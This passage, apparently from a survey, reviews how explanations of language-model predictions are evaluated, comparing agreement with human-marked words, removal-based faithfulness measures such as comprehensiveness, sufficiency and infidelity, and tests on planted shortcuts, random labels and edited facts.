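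Basu and Chakraborty compared texts within one model and one method, but someone choosing an explanation method needs to know whether the more plausible methods are also the more faithful ones. The 2020 study is more encouraging on that point. Across its published scores for nine variants of the methods, tested with BERT on e-SNLI, plausibility and faithfulness (measured by masking the top-scoring words) have a correlation of 0.80. Several variants are near-duplicates, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, but methods that did badly on one measure tended to do badly on the other. Plausibility may therefore be able to rule out a broken method, even if it can't show that a single explanation is faithful.

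Agreement with people works less well for comparing models, although that use was one of its main attractions. On e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues found that faithfulness was highest for the CNN on seven of the nine variants, while BERT agreed with people more than the CNN did, also on seven of the nine. The two measures would therefore have favoured different models.

The two measures can also rank types of explanation differently. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that score single words with explanations that score pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and a matching phrase in the evidence. The phrase pairs agreed better with human annotations, but removing the top-scoring words changed the model's answer more often when the explanation scored single words.

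Researchers now tend to treat agreement with the words people mark as a proxy for plausibility and to test faithfulness separately, as Sun (2026) does in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. She also separates both from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do a task. This distinction weakens the argument that explanations should be judged by agreement because they are made for people. If the aim is to help people, a study of people using the explanations tests that more directly than a count of shared words.

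### When the marked word is gone

Marjanović and colleagues also measured plausibility as they added noise, and it generally fell. But the human marks came from the clean text. If noise replaces both adjectives in "A superb, moving film" with mask tokens, the marks still cover the second and third positions, which no longer contain any praise. An attribution gets full credit only if it ranks the two masks highest.

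If the model now relies on "A" and "film", the only words left, a faithful attribution would rank those two first and score 0.42, the lowest possible for this sentence. The drop from 1 to 0.42 would make the explanation look worse, although it correctly reflected a change in the model. An attribution that kept its old ranking despite the noise would still score 1.

The problem is smaller for typing errors, because a reader can still recognise "artdul" as "artful" and would probably mark it again. For synonyms, it depends on the replacement. Plausibility scores under masks and under typing errors therefore measure different things, and masks may have lowered plausibility most partly because they leave a model nothing to use at the marked positions. Researchers could avoid this problem by having people mark the noisy text again, or by scoring only the words that the noise didn't change.

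### Few texts have marks

Marking words is slow, and few datasets have human marks. The 2024 study was therefore limited to three English classification tasks. Sun and colleagues used English sentence pairs and fact-checking claims. Basu and Chakraborty tested faithfulness on four English datasets and in six other languages, but only e-SNLI had human marks, so they compared faithfulness with plausibility only on that dataset.

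One exception is the set of movie reviews in the 2020 study, which run to hundreds of words, though the test set has only 199 of them. Another is a Portuguese dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, with 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians in which two experts marked the offensive words. Their average IoU was 0.67, far higher than on HateXplain. But this is still a classification task with short texts, and Muscato and colleagues say the shortage of suitable data limits how far their findings apply to other subjective tasks.

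This kind of marking suits classification because there is a single label to justify. When a model writes a paragraph, each sentence may depend on different parts of the input, so annotators would have to mark the input again for every sentence. A different model, or the same model on another run, would write a different paragraph, and the old marks would no longer fit.

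## Judging explanations by changing the input

If a word mattered to a model's output, removing it should change the output. Researchers can check this by running the model again without the word. The check needs no human annotations, so it works on any text, and it compares an explanation with the model's behaviour instead of with a person's reading. But there are many ways to remove a word, and more than one way to score the change in output.

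### Three ways to score a removal

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, defined two scores that became standard for text. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text, and let $R$ be the rationale, such as the top-scoring fifth of the words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else:

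$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = s(x) - s(R)$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model needed those words. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means the words support the prediction almost as well as the full text does. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

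Infidelity, introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests all of an attribution's scores instead of a set of top words. It compares the drop that the attribution $a$ predicts with the drop that occurs:

$$\mathrm{infd}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(a \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. For text, $I$ can be a list with a 1 for each word removed and a 0 for each word kept, so that $a \cdot I$ is the sum of the removed words' scores. Explanations with lower infidelity are better.

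A three-word review, "Superb, never disappoints", is enough to make the measures conflict. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities:

| Words left in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, never, disappoints | 0.9 |
| never, disappoints | 0.9 |
| superb, disappoints | 0.7 |
| superb, never | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| never | 0.5 |
| disappoints | 0.1 |

One explanation names "superb" and another names "never". For "superb", comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0, since the probability stays at 0.9 whether the word is removed or is the only one kept. For "never", comprehensiveness is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.4. "Never" therefore ranks first by comprehensiveness, while "superb" ranks first by sufficiency, where lower is better. Both rankings make sense because "superb" is enough for a positive answer but the model can do without it, while "never" doesn't indicate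 sentiment alone but keeps "disappoints" from lowering the score.

Infidelity depends on which changes the researcher tries. Scores of 0, 0.2 and 0 for the three words have zero infidelity when the test removes one word at a time, because they predict the effect of each removal exactly, but they have an infidelity of 0.19 when it removes two at a time. Scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 have zero infidelity on two-word removals but 0.13 on single words. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, so that choice can determine which method scores best.

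### A proof that the measures conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the three measures can contradict each other. They use a single model with four features and a top score of 20. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the measures can conflict even without a word like "disappoints" that counts against the answer. For infidelity, they remove one feature at a time. For the other two measures, they use the two highest-scoring features as the rationale.

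| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations does best on one measure. The first exactly matches the effect of removing each feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points.

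The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports a case where the measures agreed. In one comparison, its new attribution method came first and the same rival came second on all five removal measures, and retraining the model after each removal gave the same order. The test isn't neutral, because the paper proposes the winning method. A method much better than its rivals can also win on every measure even if the measures would rank close competitors differently.

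Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices that the word "faithful" leaves to the tester: what the explanation is supposed to show about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in terms of these choices, four of which are in the table.

| Measure | Claim under test | Altered inputs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
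| Comprehensiveness | Removing these words lowers the score | The text without the rationale | A single comparison |
| Sufficiency | These words alone keep the score high | The rationale alone | A single comparison |
| Infidelity | The attributions predict the size of each drop | Random changes | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The attributions rise and fall with the drops | Random sets of features, all the same size | Correlation |

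Even the last two measures differ importantly, because doubling every score in an attribution changes its infidelity but not the correlation. The doubling doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which words mattered more.

On this account, the measures capture different quantities, so better experiments can't show which is right. A list of highlighted words doesn't specify whether the words are necessary or sufficient, and someone has to decide that before testing begins. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, might be ordinary matters of measurement error.

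### Texts unlike any in training

Removing the adjectives from "A superb, moving film" leaves "A film", which a person might write. But if a researcher cuts a 200-word review down to the fifth of its words ranked most important, only 40 disconnected words remain. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, so the model's output may fall because the text is strange, regardless of what the missing words contributed.

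In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say this familiar objection needs a better argument. They point out that for a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. But people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on the random numbers and settings with which training began.

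One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer for "superb", a researcher replaces the word with the mask token, but no training example for this task contained a mask. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. When the word is masked, one copy gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.9. The comprehensiveness of "superb", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, is then 0.45 for one copy and 0.05 for the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

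A removal operator is the method a test uses to remove words from the input. Hase and colleagues compared five: deleting the words, replacing them with the mask token, replacing their vectors with zeros, hiding them from the model's attention, and averaging over possible replacement words. Some produced stranger inputs than others, but none helped as much as changing the model's training. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace tokens instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length.

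Removing text can also understate how much the model used it. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), language models can fill in missing content from memory, which limited the comprehensiveness of every method the paper tested on a set of biographies. If a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace and a researcher deletes that sentence, the model may write the same birthplace anyway, even if it relied on the sentence when it was there.

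### ICE and the random baseline

Basu and Chakraborty made their comparison with human marks using ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), a framework they designed to address two weaknesses of the raw scores. ICE compares each rationale with random ones of the same size and repeats the test with a second removal operator.

Their worked example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.78. The explanation comes from attention, the weights with which the model draws on each token as it processes the text, and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The retention score is the share of the evidence that survives:

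$$\frac{s(R) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

ICE then draws 50 random sets of two tokens and computes the same score for each. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the rationale beats. If it beats 46 of them, the win rate is 92 per cent.

The second operator, retrieval infill, replaces the unwanted tokens with tokens sampled from other texts in the dataset, excluding a list of words that would give away the label. The review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability drops to 0.61, and the retention score falls to 0.39. With this operator, the win rate is 68 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60 per cent faithful, 55 to 60 weakly faithful, 50 to 55 near random, and below 50 worse than random.

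The random baseline partly answers the out-of-distribution objection, because the random sets also leave mutilated texts. It answers the objection fully only if these texts are as strange as the ones the explanation leaves. Five neighbouring words are more likely to read as a phrase than five scattered ones, so an explanation made up of neighbouring words could have an advantage unrelated to the model's reasons for its answer.

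Very short texts cause another problem because the published formula counts a tie as a loss. A five-word text has only ten possible pairs, so the random sets will often include the rationale itself. Even if all ten pairs had different scores, a pair chosen at random would win only 45 per cent of the time on average. Longer texts have so many possible sets that this hardly matters.

### What changed with the operator

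The main experiment covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). For each task it used 500 texts and the top 20 per cent of tokens. Of the 28 attention results, five crossed the 55 per cent line when Basu and Chakraborty changed the operator.

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
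|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |

Three of these five started near the cutoff and moved by less than nine points. The other 23 verdicts stayed the same. On the three tasks with short texts, the median advantage of deletion over infill was 1.7 points, so the choice of operator usually made little difference.

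The choice between deletion and infill sometimes made a large difference. On sentence pairs with Llama 3.2, attention scored 44 points higher with deletion than with infill, while gradient explanations scored about 84 per cent with deletion and 83 with infill. A researcher who used only deletion would rate the two methods about equal, with attention slightly ahead, and would miss the 41-point lead that gradients had with infill. On long reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rates, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long text damages it so much that keeping the right words doesn't preserve the prediction.

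Using the mask token would have changed the results more. In a small test of GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 60 per cent when words were deleted and 13 per cent when they were replaced with an unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty regard the outputs from such replacements as degenerate and leave these operators out for models that generate text. The result suggests caution about any study that applies the same replacement token to both BERT-like and GPT-like models.

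One weakness of infill is that a borrowed token can carry evidence for a label. Of 490 filled-in texts checked, 3.7 per cent contained a token that should not have been there. Win rates on the affected texts differed by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The list of forbidden words also omitted topic words for the news task.

### Explanations that did worse than random

With deletion, 18 of 56 English results had win rates below 50 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that nearly a third of the explanations were worse than random. In one case, the gradient gave the word "a" the highest score in a review full of praise.

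Many of the 18 results are too close to 50 to support that conclusion. Six lie within three points of 50 and nine within five, while the published 95 per cent intervals for mid-range results extend about five points either way. If all 56 explanations had been random, about 28 should have fallen below 50, so as a group they did better than chance. The clearest difference was between methods, with 14 of the 28 gradient results below 50, compared with 4 of the 28 for attention. This is a reason to distrust the gradient method the study used, but not Integrated Gradients, which the study left out for the larger models because it needed too much memory.

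A test on BERT compared each rationale from LIME and Integrated Gradients with 100 random sets per text to check whether it was significantly better than random. On 500 short reviews, 11.4 per cent of the LIME rationales passed, and none from Integrated Gradients did. The test's settings partly explain the zero. A rationale that beats all 100 random sets gets a p-value of 1/101, and the correction for testing 500 texts at once accepts that value only if at least 50 texts reach it. Integrated Gradients could therefore have beaten every random set on 49 texts and still scored zero. This makes win rates averaged over many texts more informative here than verdicts on single explanations.

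### Raw scores on reasoning steps

The random baseline made the most difference in a study that compared it with raw scores. Basu and Chakraborty had ten models write out their reasoning on six tasks and applied two measures to the steps, giving 120 combinations. The test removed or kept whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. They counted raw scores above 0.5 and win rates above 55 per cent as positive.

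The raw score and the win rate led to different conclusions in 53 of the 120 combinations, and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. On a set of commonsense questions, for example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19 per cent. Removing the selected steps had a large effect on the answer, but removing random steps usually had at least as large an effect.

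*ERASER* has no pass mark, so the count of 53 depends on thresholds that Basu and Chakraborty chose. But the raw scores in the disputed cases typically ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, so a slightly stricter threshold would have changed little. Raw scores can still help compare two rationales of the same size on the same text, because the general damage from removing words affects both. They can't show that either rationale is better than words picked at random.

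### Training the model on cut-up text

Several researchers have tried to make altered texts familiar to the model. One early approach, remove and retrain, deletes the words that an explanation method ranks highest and trains a new model on the rest. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object in *F-Fidelity* that the gaps can leak information. If an explanation method tends to give its highest ranks to words near the end of positive reviews, the new model can learn to recognise positive reviews by where the gaps are. The approach also requires a separate model for every explanation method.

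F-Fidelity fine-tunes one model on texts with random gaps, so that the gaps carry no information about any explanation method. The test then removes a random part of the rationale and never exceeds the amount of removal that the model saw in fine-tuning. For a text of $n$ words, a rationale of $s$ words and a chosen share $\alpha^+$ of the rationale, the number of words removed is at most

$$\min(\alpha^+ s,\ \beta n)$$

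where $\beta$ is the largest share removed in fine-tuning. With a 200-word review, a 50-word rationale, $\alpha^+ = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes 20 words instead of 25.

F-Fidelity's benefit for text is uncertain. In tests on explanations of known quality, it clearly improved on plain removal for images, but with an LSTM on two text tasks, plain removal already ranked the explanations almost perfectly.

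Another objection, from Basu and Chakraborty, is that fine-tuning produces a different model, while an auditor needs to know about the one people are using. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each dataset, compared with minutes for ICE, and outsiders who have only API access to a model can't do it.

Hase and colleagues avoid the first problem by training the model on texts with missing words before anyone uses it. They paired every training text with a copy that kept 5 to 50 per cent of its words, chosen at random, and gave both the same label. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but the models handled missing words much better. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets after fine-tuning RoBERTa in a similar way with masks.

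Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs extend the idea to pre-training in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company's eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text hidden, so a mask comes to signify missing information at that position. They consider an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change to within a set tolerance, which is close to requiring low infidelity, and the change is of a kind used in training.

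The second condition gives removal a clearer meaning but has drawbacks. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The approach does not help with models already trained in the usual way. It also does not resolve the conflict between the measures, since a model trained on every fragment of "Superb, never disappoints" could still return the probabilities in the table.

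### Removing equal numbers of words

A rationale that contains the whole text explains nothing, yet it has perfect sufficiency and usually the highest comprehensiveness that deletion can achieve. Explanation length is therefore a confound, since it varies with explanation quality and could by itself produce the difference in scores. ICE controls for length by giving every method the same share of tokens.

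Some newer measures use each word's attribution as the probability of keeping that word, rather than fixing the share of words in advance, so they can test all the scores at once. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this rewards methods whose scores are generally high. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat all the established methods in that comparison, apparently because they kept more of the review.

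Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to give the required average. For example, a power of one half turns scores of 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.70 without changing their order. They repeat the test at averages from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models tested, as one would hope. But on comprehensiveness, they matched or beat three of the eight real methods on each model. The real methods beat random scores only when the sufficiency test kept, or the comprehensiveness test removed, more than about half of the words.

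Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On the model where its lead was larger, the lead came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions whose scores are several times higher than those on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, plain attention and a method that blanks out one token at a time inside the network both have higher averages than Grad-ELLM. No method dominated on sufficiency, which is further evidence that the choice of measure affects the ranking in practice as well as in constructed examples.

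Comparing two methods on the same number of words is fair to both, but it leaves open what that number should be, and the choice can change which method wins. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on German texts with the top 10 per cent of tokens, gradients had a win rate of 55 per cent and attention had 47 per cent. With the top 50 per cent, gradients fell to 42 per cent and attention rose to 67 per cent.

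### Letting the use decide

Sun suggests that no single measure is enough for every task. If so, the purpose of the explanation might determine which measure to use. Shanklin and colleagues examine how well this works in a case from consumer credit. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors.

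In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the first two factors 2 of the 4 points, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure was a mistake, the applicant would not learn from the notice to check it.

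Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to the same numbers, favour different notices. The total is 9.5, and the table shows how much of it disappears.

| Reasons named | Drop if both are corrected (high is good) | Drop if only these two remain (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, credit use | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The comprehensiveness column, which puts late payments and credit use first, is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. A regulator who wants to check that the stated reasons could account for the denial might prefer the sufficiency column, which puts late payments and inquiries first. Under the law, notices should serve both purposes by helping applicants improve and discouraging lenders from hiding discrimination.

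The setting settles the choice of reference applicant. An applicant needs to know what separated the application from an approval, and the regulator's guidance gives the example of a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies over one with an excellent record. They find no comparable rule for joint effects. Ranking factors by what each would change alone also fails: if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight.

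A test of an explanation for a loan denial can compare the applicant with one who barely qualifies. Most uses of language models offer less guidance about what to compare an input with. A film review, for example, has no equivalent of that applicant, so whoever runs the test has to decide what should replace a missing word.

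## Testing the measures on explanations known to be right or wrong

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, by Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), opens with four explanations of a classifier's answer on one film review. Sufficiency ranked the LIME explanation last, while another measure, the share of top-scoring words that must be removed before the answer changes, ranked it first. To settle such conflicts, Chan and colleagues proposed testing each measure on pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better, and counting how often the better one gets the better score. If a measure often fails this test, there is little reason to trust its ranking of explanation methods.

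### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues call the success rate diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ scores better than $v$ on measure $F$. A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that chooses between explanations at random has 0.5.

For the bad explanation in each pair, they gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. These scores don't depend on the model, so they can match its behaviour only by chance. For the good explanation, they used either LIME, or a method that leaves out one word at a time, or one of four gradient-based variants. They acknowledge a paradox, since they could be certain that the good explanation is better only if they already had the trustworthy measure they were looking for. They therefore use pairs in which it is very likely better,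 and prove that if the probability of a wrong pair is below $\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

They tested six measures on 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two models. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
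| Scores track the probability as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Scores track the drop from removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the answer flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and take little compute. Most of the failures in the last row are ties, which make its score look far worse than guessing. Removing one word rarely changes an answer, so both explanations usually score zero, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The measure is too coarse to compare most pairs, which is a different fault from preferring the wrong explanation.

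The top scores are also hard to interpret. If the random scores were more faithful in a quarter of the pairs, a perfect measure would get 75 per cent. Chan and colleagues presume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Two of their gradient variants average a word's gradient values, the step that brought input times gradient close to chance in the 2020 diagnostic study. Basu and Chakraborty later found that gradient explanations did worse than random words in half of their tests on larger models. Comparing explanations with random scores is also an easy test, since someone choosing a method usually has to compare two serious candidates.

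### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can be more certain which words a model relies on when they control what it learns. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to copies of real training texts and labeled the copies according to those words. In the simplest version, any text containing "#0" is negative and any text containing "#1" is positive. "A superb, #0 moving film" is therefore labeled negative, and a faithful explanation should rank "#0" as the most important word. In two harder versions, the label depends on whether two words occur together or on their order.

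Two checks showed that the model used the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data got almost every text with a planted shortcut right, while a model trained only on the original data got 50 per cent right on the same texts. The first model therefore needed the planted words to do so well. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed.

Bastings and colleagues then measured the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. The ranges below cover three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

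| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The best method on BERT was the plain gradient, which Marjanović and colleagues left out of the 2024 study as too noisy. The gradient worked only when measured by the length of its vector, and it did much worse on the LSTM. A method that found easy shortcuts could also miss harder ones. On the LSTM, input times gradient found every single-word shortcut but only 35 per cent of the planted words in one of the two-word tests.

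These results come from one training run per model, and the shortcuts are simple. But the test fits a real use of explanations, since a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on stray words needs a method that finds them. The test can also check measures, since a sound one should rate the gradient's length above the gradient's average on these BERT models.

### Data with nothing to find

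In the opposite test, the model has nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. The labels were random, so neither the tokens nor their positions predicted them. As expected, the models performed at chance. Kamp and colleagues trained each model from ten random starts and recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first.

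If there is no preference for any position, each of the 20 should come first about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the observed distribution was from this even one using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Position bias | BERT, three datasets | ModernBERT, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
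| Integrated Gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |

A model can pick up accidental preferences from its pre-training or random initialisation, so a bias in this table may not come from the explanation method. Comparing the methods gives better evidence, because all six explained the same models on the same texts. The plain gradient differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token in ModernBERT.

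Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't reveal the problem. Both were close to zero for every method on the dataset for which Kamp and colleagues report them, since removing a token hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing. These scores were correct in a sense, because no token mattered. The position test, however, uses each method's highest-scoring token, even if all the method's scores are tiny.

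The bias may also matter less when a model has a strong signal to use. In a second experiment, both models learned almost perfectly to recognise texts about causes and effects. Kamp and colleagues put three causal sentences in all six possible orders, so that the strongest sentence appeared equally often in each place. The biases were mostly small, and the plain gradient was no longer the most biased method. This may be why the plain gradient did so well on planted shortcuts, which gave BERT a strong signal. Researchers could also run the random-label test on GPT-2 and OPT to see whether position explains SmoothGrad's suspiciously steady scores in the 2024 study.

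### Editing what a model knows

Random scores work as a bad attribution, but a bad written explanation has to give a plausible reason that isn't the model's, because any sensible measure could reject random text as nonsense. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce such explanations by changing what the model treats as true.

Their example is the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They edit one copy of a model to hold that Berlin is the capital, and another to hold that London is. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure, applied to the first copy, should give this explanation a higher score than the one about London. With $e_i$ as the explanation that fits the edited model and $e'_i$ as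 the one that doesn't, diagnosticity over $n$ pairs is

$$D(F) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[F(e_i) > F(e'_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

The Paris question belongs to the first of four tasks, fact checking. The second uses analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". If an edit makes another city the French capital, the answer is still France, but only because Paris is a French city. In the third, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer stays two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. The fourth requires several steps of reasoning. For example, Julius Caesar had three children, so he has fewer living relatives than Genghis Khan whether an edit gives Genghis Khan seven children or eleven.

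Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the range and average over the eight combinations of task and model. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works for both explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it.

| Measure | Sign of a faithful explanation | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | If an inserted word changes the answer, the explanation mentions it | 0.00 | 0.00 |
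| Simulatability | It helps another model predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Answer and explanation depend on the same input words | 0.35–0.90 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | The same | 0.32–0.94 | 0.56 |
| Early Answering | Cutting off a third of it changes the answer | 0.29–0.75 | 0.46 |
| Filler Tokens | Replacing it with dots changes the answer | 0.27–0.82 | 0.49 |
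| Adding Mistakes | Putting an error in it changes the answer | 0.41–0.60 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording it leaves the answer alone | 0.51–0.61 | 0.55 |

No measure was reliably better than chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight of its scores above 0.5, though only five were significantly above it. The results of several measures depended heavily on the model. On the fact-checking task, Filler Tokens chose the right explanation 82 per cent of the time on Qwen and 28 per cent on Gemma.

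### Ties and continuous scores

The two measures at the top of the table aren't as bad as they look. Counterfactual Edits adds a random adjective or adverb to the question, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises the resulting text as unnatural. Neither the Berlin explanation nor the London one is likely to mention the new word, so both get the same verdict. The formula counts matching verdicts as a failure, as it did for the measure based on removing the top word. A score of zero therefore means the measure can't separate these pairs, but it might still work on other kinds of explanation.

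Ties also affect the comparison between yes/no measures and continuous ones. The last four measures in the table were originally yes/no tests of whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava instead scored them by how much the answer's probability changed, which raised diagnosticity on Qwen by 0.28 to 0.82. The largest gain was for Filler Tokens in fact checking, from 0.01 to 0.82.

Continuous scores are more useful for comparing two explanations because they rarely tie, but on Qwen they were right only slightly more often than chance. They averaged 0.55 over the four measures and four tasks.

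The measures did not consistently score higher on larger models. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with four measures on instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, Paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.85 to 0.94 on object counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.58 to 0.40 on analogies. The type of training mattered at least as much as size. On fact checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.82 on the base 7-billion-parameter model and 0.30 on the instruction-trained model of the same size.

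### Whether the edits take hold

All of this assumes that the edited model reasons from the edited fact. In the main experiments, the edit is only a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to accept a new fact. The model still has what it learned about Paris in training and may use that instead.

Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edits had worked by comparing how predictable each explanation was to the edited model. If an edit worked, the matching explanation should usually be more predictable. This was true of nearly all pairs in fact checking, but of fewer than half in the analogy task. They suspect that the analogy edits conflicted with facts the models had learned too well. The two best scores in the table, 0.90 and 0.94 for CC-SHAP, both come from the analogy task, which has the least trustworthy answer key. CC-SHAP never scored above 0.60 on the other three tasks.

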